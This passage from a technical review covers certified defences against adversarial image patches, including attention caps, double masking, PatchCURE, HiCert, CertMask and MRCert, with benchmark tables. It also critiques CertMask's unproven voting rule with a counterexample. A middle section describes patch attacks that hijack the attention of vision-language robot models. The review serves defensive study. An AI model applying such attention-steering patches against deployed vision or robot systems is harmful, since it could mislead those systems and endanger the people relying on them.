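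Yuan and colleagues tested the defence against ten attack methods, including Attention-Fool and one that averages over random variations, the usual way to attack a randomised defence. The defence helped against all ten, but some of the benefit may have come from attacks stalling. The slope of z/(1 + |z|) is 1 when z is 0 and only 0.01 when z is 9, so gradients provide little information about how to change a strong match. The tanh curve in Clipped BagNet has the same problem.

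The exact value of the cap made little difference. The attacker's overlap on SegFormer stayed between 34.1% and 37.7% for T between 0.2 and 0.6. It helps explain this that T affects the matches only through a logarithm. With 197 tokens, raising T from 0.2 to 0.6 raises c only from 3.9 to 5.7. Squashing the matches into a narrow range may matter more than the exact maximum.

### Why a cap on attention doesn't limit the output

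The proof that no attention weight exceeds T is correct, but it doesn't certify any prediction. One reason is that the cap applies to each token separately, while a patch can cover several. If a patch controls 4 of 197 tokens and T is 0.3, the tokens can together receive

(4 × 84)/(4 × 84 + 193) = 64%

of a query's attention, and 9 tokens can receive 80%. A 16-pixel patch that doesn't line up with the grid already touches four squares.

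The cap also limits only the attention weights, not the value vectors. A value vector 1,000 times as long as the others still dominates the average with a weight of 0.3. Transformers rescale their tokens before each attention layer, which keeps the vectors from growing without limit, but the layer's learned weights can lengthen them again. A patch's influence therefore has a maximum, but as with an undefended BagNet, that maximum is too large to be useful.

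The largest obstacle is depth. After the first layer, every token contains some of the patch's content, so in the second layer all 197 tokens may carry the attacker's influence. Capping each token's attention weight at 0.3 then doesn't limit their combined influence, because the weights still add up to 1. Capping the weights in every layer doesn't solve this, since a cap can't remove the patch's content from a token. Later layers can also magnify a small change.

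Clipped BagNet avoids this problem because it only adds values after limiting them. To get a similar guarantee for a transformer, the defender would have to trace the worst case through every later layer, as Chiang and colleagues did for small convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues note that bounds calculated this way become looser as networks get deeper.

### Attention attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

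Recent work has moved from classifiers to models that combine images with language. Vision-language-action models, for example, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attacks them by increasing the share of attention from action-related words that goes to the patch. The attack's objective also requires this increase to exceed the largest increase for any other area by a set margin.

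*DRIFT* (2026) measured the effect of another such attack on π₀, a robot model that had to pick up a bowl. The patch covered 3.5% of the camera image's 256 tokens. That area received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" without the patch, and 28% to 33% with it during the first three steps of a failed attempt.

Those figures also show a practical weakness of capping single weights. The patch covers about nine tokens, so each receives less than 4% of the attention on average. A cap of 30% per token would rarely apply at that level. However, the figures are averages over all layers and heads, so individual weights may have been much higher.

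*Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that drawing every query to one token works only with global dot-product attention. In deformable attention, each token attends to only a few sampled points. Alam and colleagues attacked it with two patches, one that redirects the sampling to the other, which carries the harmful content. Restricting where a token can attend therefore complicates the attack but doesn't rule it out.

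Most of the new defences for these models train attention to stay in the right place instead of setting a limit on it. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that earlier defences for robots either slow the model down or correct its overall representation of the image without stabilising attention. Its method retrains the model to correct the attention that determines the robot's actions, which adds no computation when the robot is running. *VLAGuard* (2026) also trains how attention moves over time, because a robot that has started attending to a patch often stays fixed on it for many steps. For models that match images with text, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method, TGA-ZSR, which trains attention on attacked images to resemble attention on clean ones. Such training can make known attacks less effective, but it does not narrow the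 range of possible attention weights.

Other defences detect and suppress unusual tokens. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) applies random transformations to such tokens and reports accuracy within 2 to 3% of the baseline on two transformers. Filtered-ViT, the median-filtering defence by Khanal and colleagues, had 79.8% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under attack with four patches.

These defences must allow for unusual tokens in clean images too. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), vision transformers regularly give very large norms and a disproportionate share of attention to a few background squares, often near the edge of the image. These tokens help to stabilise attention, so clipping or removing them may lower clean accuracy. As a remedy, the survey describes extra tokens called registers, which take over this role and leave the image's own tokens with more normal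 values. A designer could add registers before applying a cap, so that the cap removes less legitimate attention.

A patch also doesn't have to be the most conspicuous part of the image. *IAP* (2025) made nearly invisible patches and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the areas most important to a network's decision, to find the most important point in each attacked image. With the base version of Swin, that point lay outside the patch in 81.3% of the images. A defence that removed only the area around that point would have missed most of these patches.

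## Since 2022: hiding the patch from the classifier

Small regions make certificates possible, but they also make classifiers less accurate. Xiang and Mittal, who helped to develop PatchGuard, put its clean accuracy on ImageNet at 55% to 60% with BagNet, when undefended networks of the time reached 80% to 90%. Low clean accuracy also limits certified accuracy, because a defence can't certify an image that it misclassifies without a patch. Their next defence, *PatchCleanser*, masks parts of the image, then runs an ordinary network that isn't restricted to small regions. Once a mask hides the patch, the patch can't affect the network's output, so the defence doesn't have to limit any region's score.

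### Two rounds of masks

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries a fixed set of masks, at least one of which must cover the whole patch wherever it lies. If the patch is p pixels wide, masks p + s − 1 pixels wide, placed every s pixels, are enough. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, masks 64 pixels wide, placed every 33 pixels, need six positions along each side, or 36 in total. Each mask hides about 8% of the image.

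One round of masking can reveal an attack, as in Minority Report, but it can't show which label is right, since the attacker may control the other 35 predictions. PatchCleanser therefore adds a second round:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label, leave it in place and add every mask in the set in turn. If all these two-mask predictions repeat the minority label, return it.
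3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Image 1 from the ten-region example illustrates the procedure, assuming that masking a region removes its scores. Suppose the attacker sets A's score to 0 and B's to 1,000 in two neighbouring regions. A mask two regions wide has nine possible positions. In eight of them, at least one attacked region remains visible and B wins. The remaining position hides both attacked regions, and A wins by 48 to 16. Only this one position favours A, but A still wins whichever second mask the defence adds, so PatchCleanser returns A.

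The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask M hides the patch, so the prediction under M is correct. If all the first-round predictions agree, they are all correct.

If the one-mask predictions disagree, any wrong minority label fails the test. Adding M to the mask that gave the wrong label hides the patch and leaves the clean image under two masks. The network classifies that image correctly, which contradicts the wrong label. If the right label is in the minority, M passes, because adding any second mask also leaves the clean image under two masks. If the right label is the majority, every minority label fails and PatchCleanser returns the majority label. The proof requires no limit on the network's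 scores or receptive field.

PatchCleanser also fails on Image 2, even though nobody has attacked it. Masking A's only strong region changes the prediction to B, and the prediction stays B under every second mask, so PatchCleanser returns B. The method relies on the network recognising an object from what remains visible. Large receptive fields make this easier but don't guarantee it.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* reports that PatchCleanser lowered a normally trained network's accuracy under a real patch from 76.1% to 72.8%, because the network misclassified the masked signs.

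### Results, and the contribution of the network

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, *PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy in 2022, compared with PatchGuard's earlier 54.6% and 26.0%. Xiang and Mittal say this certified accuracy exceeded even the clean accuracy of earlier defences. That is true for PatchGuard, BagCert, Clipped BagNet and the original column voting, but not for Salman and colleagues' transformer, which had already reached 73.2% clean accuracy by voting.

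Some of the improvement comes from the vision transformer that PatchCleanser used. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser's results with three networks. One of them is ResMLP, which, like MLP-Mixer, divides the image into squares but has no attention.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
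| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The transformer adds about 9 points of certified accuracy over the ResNet but only 2.3 points of clean accuracy. Even with the ResNet, PatchCleanser certifies twice as many images as PatchGuard. The defence lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any of the three.

### The cost in computing time

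With 36 masks, checking a certificate takes 666 runs of the network, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. Classifying an image takes fewer, because PatchCleanser stops if the first 36 predictions agree and tests the minority labels only if they don't.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared speeds on a single workstation graphics card. An undefended transformer, ViT-B, classified 191.7 images per second, BagCert 181.4, PatchGuard 177.4 and PatchCleanser 2.1. BagCert and PatchGuard, which limit or mask local scores, were therefore more than 80 times as fast as PatchCleanser, but they certified far fewer images.

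PatchCURE combines the two approaches. It splits a network into a front part with small receptive fields and a back part that uses information from the whole image. The front part runs once, and the patch can affect only a few of its output features. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to groups of features instead of pixels, so only the back part has to run again for each mask.

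Xiang and colleagues build the front part by dividing the transformer's 14 × 14 tokens into groups and letting each token attend only within its group. A corrupted token can then affect only its own group. Each group is either a full-height column 16 or 32 pixels wide or a block 32 pixels square. During training, random masks cover some features so the back part learns to work without them.

The table compares several versions on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. The second column shows how many of ViT-B's 12 attention layers belong to the restricted front. In the BagNet version, the whole network has small receptive fields.

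| Defence | Restricted layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel columns | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 16-pixel columns | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel blocks | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-17 | all | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel columns | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
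| PatchCURE, 32-pixel columns | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel columns | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel blocks | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | – | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | – | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its own paper because Xiang and colleagues left out the extra training images used there.

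The fastest PatchCURE version is almost as fast as an undefended ViT-B. Its clean accuracy is 23.7 points higher than PatchGuard's, and its certified accuracy is 18.2 points higher. After its 12 restricted layers, it has only an average and a linear layer, as in BagNet, so it is as simple to run as the older defences. However, it hides the features the patch could have touched and checks whether the answer changes, rather than clipping the scores.

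Moving layers from the front to the back improves accuracy, but the gains are small with 32-pixel columns. Going from 12 restricted layers to none adds 3.6 points of certified accuracy and makes the defence almost ten times slower.

The shape of the groups matters more. By the formula for affected outputs, a 32-pixel patch can touch two of the seven 32-pixel columns, or a 2 × 2 window in the 7 × 7 grid of blocks. A mask over two columns hides 29% of the image, while a mask over four blocks hides 8%. This probably explains most of the difference between 47.8% and 61.6% when no layers are restricted. But blocks are much slower because they need 36 mask positions, while columns need six.

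Wide masks also do badly when the evidence for a class is concentrated in one part of the image. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, PatchCURE with 32-pixel columns and six restricted layers had 95.7% clean accuracy but only 33.8% certified accuracy. One likely reason is that a mask over two columns can hide most of a digit.

A larger network can improve results about as much as a different split does. With all its layers restricted to 32-pixel columns, ViT-Large certified 47.7% of the images at 58.0 images per second, compared with 44.2% for ViT-B. ViT-Large was about as fast and accurate as ViT-B with nine restricted layers, but it used more than twice as much memory.

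### What small regions cost under equal conditions

The original comparison of 55% to 60% against 80% to 90% mixed the effect of small regions with differences in training and architecture. Xiang and colleagues retrained several undefended networks on the same ImageNet images, using a modern training recipe for each family.

| Undefended network | Receptive field | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 67.3% |
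| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 80.1% |
| ViT-B, blocks | 32 × 32 pixels | 72.7% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel columns | 224 × 32 pixels | 79.4% |
| ViT-B | whole image | 83.7% |

BagNet-17 had reached only 56.5% accuracy in the PatchGuard experiments, so better training closed much of the gap. Small square regions still lower accuracy by 7 to 13 points, depending on the network and region size, while full-height columns lower it by about 4 points.

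The best-controlled comparison of certified accuracy is between the two block versions of PatchCURE, because both use ViT-B, the same training images and two rounds of masking. Restricting all 12 layers to 32-pixel blocks lowers clean accuracy from 82.5% to 71.3% and certified accuracy from 61.6% to 46.8%, but makes the defence almost 80 times faster.

The BagNet results show that the older defences had weaknesses besides small regions. PatchGuard certified 26.0% of the images with BagNet-17, and PatchCURE certifies 44.1% with regions of the same size. Better training accounts for the whole 10.8-point gain in clean accuracy, since the undefended network improved by the same amount. The 18.1-point gain in certified accuracy is larger, so some of it probably comes from double masking or from training with masked features, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those two changes.

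### Certifying an alarm

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE guarantee the right label, which researchers call certified recovery. PatchGuard++ guarantees either the right label or an alarm. This weaker guarantee, called certified detection, needs only one round of masking.

Xiang and colleagues tested both guarantees with the fastest version of PatchCURE. For recovery, it had 78.3% clean and 44.2% certified accuracy. For detection, both figures were 64.7%. Detection, the weaker guarantee, covers many more images, but its false alarms lower clean accuracy by 13.6 points. The two detection figures are equal because a clean image passes without an alarm and has a certificate under the same condition, that every masked prediction gives the right label. ViP, the transformer defence that also has a voting version, had the best detection result in that comparison, 74.6%, and processed 2.5 images per second.

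These detectors can't certify an image that the network gets wrong under even one mask. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended detection to many of those images with HiCert, a defence described in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. HiCert raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one or has confidence below a set limit. It certifies an image if every wrong masked prediction has confidence below that limit.

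This works because the mask that hides the patch gives the same prediction as it would on the clean image. Suppose the patch has produced a wrong label. If the masked prediction is right, it differs from that label and triggers the alarm. If it is wrong, the certificate ensures that its confidence is low, which also triggers the alarm. PatchGuard++ instead ignores low-confidence predictions to avoid false alarms.

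With a 2% patch on ImageNet, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 9.1 points for ViP and 0.1 for HiCert. If ViP's certified accuracy was again about 74.6%, HiCert's would be close to 84%.

This figure measures something different from PatchCleanser's 62.1%, and even from ViP's 74.6%. A HiCert certificate can cover a clean image that sets off the alarm even without a patch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could certify everything by raising an alarm on every image. They accept more alarms in return for safety, and give the example of a cliff warning that a network misclassifies as a sign for no speed limit. An alarm on the clean sign is useful there, and an older detector can't guarantee that a patch won't suppress it. For a system with nobody to respond to alarms, the share of clean images that raise no alarm matters as much as the certified share.

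### CertMask and the claim of one round

Lyu and colleagues claim CertMask can recover the right label with a single round of masking. They report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser with the same kind of transformer. If the guarantee holds, this is by far the best result for certified recovery.

CertMask arranges its masks so that, for any possible patch, a fixed number of them, c, each hide it completely. The main tests use c = 6. If the predictions on the masked images all agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly c times, it returns that class, on the reasoning that the c predictions made with the patch hidden are all correct. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

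The paper's four theorems concern the number of masks needed to cover every patch. They don't prove that the last two rules return the right label, and Image 1 provides a counterexample. In the milder attack from earlier, A scores 0 and B scores 17 in two neighbouring regions in the middle of the row. The nine masks hide every possible patch exactly once, so c = 1.

| Position of the mask | Number of masks | A to B | Prediction |
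|---|---|---|---|
| Hides both attacked regions | 1 | 48 to 16 | A |
| Hides one attacked region | 2 | 42 to 31 | A |
| Hides neither | 6 | 36 to 46 | B |

A appears three times and B six times. Neither appears exactly once, so the majority rule returns B, which is wrong. With six copies of each mask, which CertMask allows, the counts become 18 and 36, and the rule still returns B. Yet the classifier predicts A on the clean image under any mask or pair of masks. PatchCleanser would return A, because the prediction under the mask that covers the patch remains A when any second mask is added.

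CertMask's reported certified accuracy of 75.5% also looks more like a detection result. It is close to the 74.3% and 74.6% of the two best detectors in the PatchCURE comparison, which only require correct predictions under single masks. Meeting that requirement would justify an alarm, but not the label that CertMask returns. The 75.5% shouldn't count as certified recovery without a proof for CertMask's voting rule.

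The saving in computation depends on how many masks each method uses. CertMask's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But for a 32-pixel patch, CertMask's masks are only 48 pixels wide, so by the paper's formula it needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them to cover every patch six times. That is more than the 666 runs in a full PatchCleanser certificate.

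### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's usual certificate fails on an attacked image because the prediction without a mask is wrong and differs from the prediction when a mask hides the patch. MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, can certify such an image.

The certificate assumes that the input is either a clean image or a clean image with one patch. If there is a patch, changing the area it covers could restore the clean image. So if the defence can prove that no change to any one patch-sized area would alter its label for the input, that label must match its label for the clean image. The certificate therefore shows that a patch hasn't changed the label, but the label can still be wrong if the defence misclassifies the clean image.

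An attacked input already contains one patch, and the proof must cover a second, so MRCert uses up to four masks. If all two-mask predictions match the unmasked prediction, MRCert returns that label and certifies it if adding a third mask never changes the result. If any two-mask prediction differs, MRCert looks for a first mask whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added. Such a mask presumably hides a patch, so MRCert returns its prediction and certifies it if it also stays the same under any three further masks.

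If a clean image keeps its label under any four masks, MRCert returns and certifies that label for every version of the image with one patch. The last column of the table shows how many ImageNet images meet this stricter condition. VOT is a recent defence that counts votes. Zhou and colleagues used the same base model for all three defences.

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after an attack |
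|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert hardly changes clean accuracy, but the share of clean images it certifies against the larger patch is 13.9 percentage points lower than PatchCURE's. The 15.6% is also the share that two-patch masking could certify against two 32-pixel patches, because the condition is the same. Neither VOT nor PatchCURE could certify any images against two 48-pixel patches.

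Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. The undefended network misclassified all of them. PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly but certified none, while MRCert classified 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. A user of PatchCURE would get more correct labels but wouldn't know which ones to rely on.

Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card. That is about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a camera. Zhou and colleagues put PatchCleanser's time at 38 to 40 hours, so the extra masks haven't made certification slower than in earlier work.

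### Verifying a network without adding a defence

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, try to prove that an existing network withstands a patch. Like Chiang and colleagues' interval method, theirs works out how an attack's effects could spread through the layers, without masking the image or changing how the network combines its evidence.

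The image is divided into fixed groups of pixels, and the attacker may alter at most q of them, each by a distance of at most ε. The verifier looks for the attack that maximises a rival class's score minus the true class's score. If the maximum is zero or less, no permitted attack can raise that rival's score above the true class's.

Solving this exactly involves an on-or-off choice for every group and every neuron, which takes too long for all but tiny networks. Nakagawa and colleagues first replace the neurons' exact rules with looser ones that form a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over a table of products of the network's values. They then replace the choice of groups with one limit on the total change:

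‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ qε

where δᵢ is the change in group i and ‖δᵢ‖ is its length. Every permitted attack satisfies this limit, since it changes at most q groups by at most ε each. The limit also admits some attacks that the original rules forbid, such as small changes spread over many groups. If the verifier finds no successful attack among all of these, the network is safe against the permitted ones. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive.

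In small tests, replacing the choice of groups cut the computing time to less than 3% of the original and raised the estimated maximum by only 0.34% on average. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on attacked MNIST images, the method verified 91% of 100 test images, compared with 70% for the best of three older verifiers. On a larger, normally trained network, however, two of the older verifiers verified 84%, compared with 69% for the new method.

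These percentages aren't comparable with the certified accuracies above. The attacker in the 91% result could alter one fixed group of four pixels by a total distance of 0.1, while a patch attacker could change the same pixels from black to white, a distance of 2. The verifier also checked only one chosen rival class instead of all nine. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only small, fully connected networks and left modern architectures and high-resolution images to future work.

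### The best results in 2026 and the place of score limits

PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy from 2022 is still close to the best for guaranteeing the right label on ImageNet against one patch covering 2% of the image. Lyu and colleagues cite 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy for MSGreedyCutout, which they describe as the strongest earlier defence for transformers. If CertMask's 75.5% doesn't count, the record has risen by less than 3 points in about four years, and some of that gain could come from the network or its training.

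None of the leading methods for this task limits local scores. PatchCURE's fast versions still use small receptive fields to limit how many features a patch can affect, but they then hide those features instead of limiting the size of the scores.

Defences that count votes, such as CostCert by Zhou and colleagues, still limit the influence of individual patches. Voting is now clearly worse than masking at guaranteeing a single label. With the same base model and a 32-pixel patch, VOT's clean accuracy is 10 points lower than PatchCURE's, and the share of images it certifies is 12.2 points lower.

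Voting remains competitive when a defence has to certify an image that has already been attacked. With 32-pixel patches on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Zhou and colleagues found that VOT could do this for 28.6% of the images and MRCert for 28.2%, although MRCert's clean accuracy was 8.3 points higher. Voting can tolerate a patch already in the image if the lead is large enough, whereas a masking defence first has to find a mask that hides the patch.
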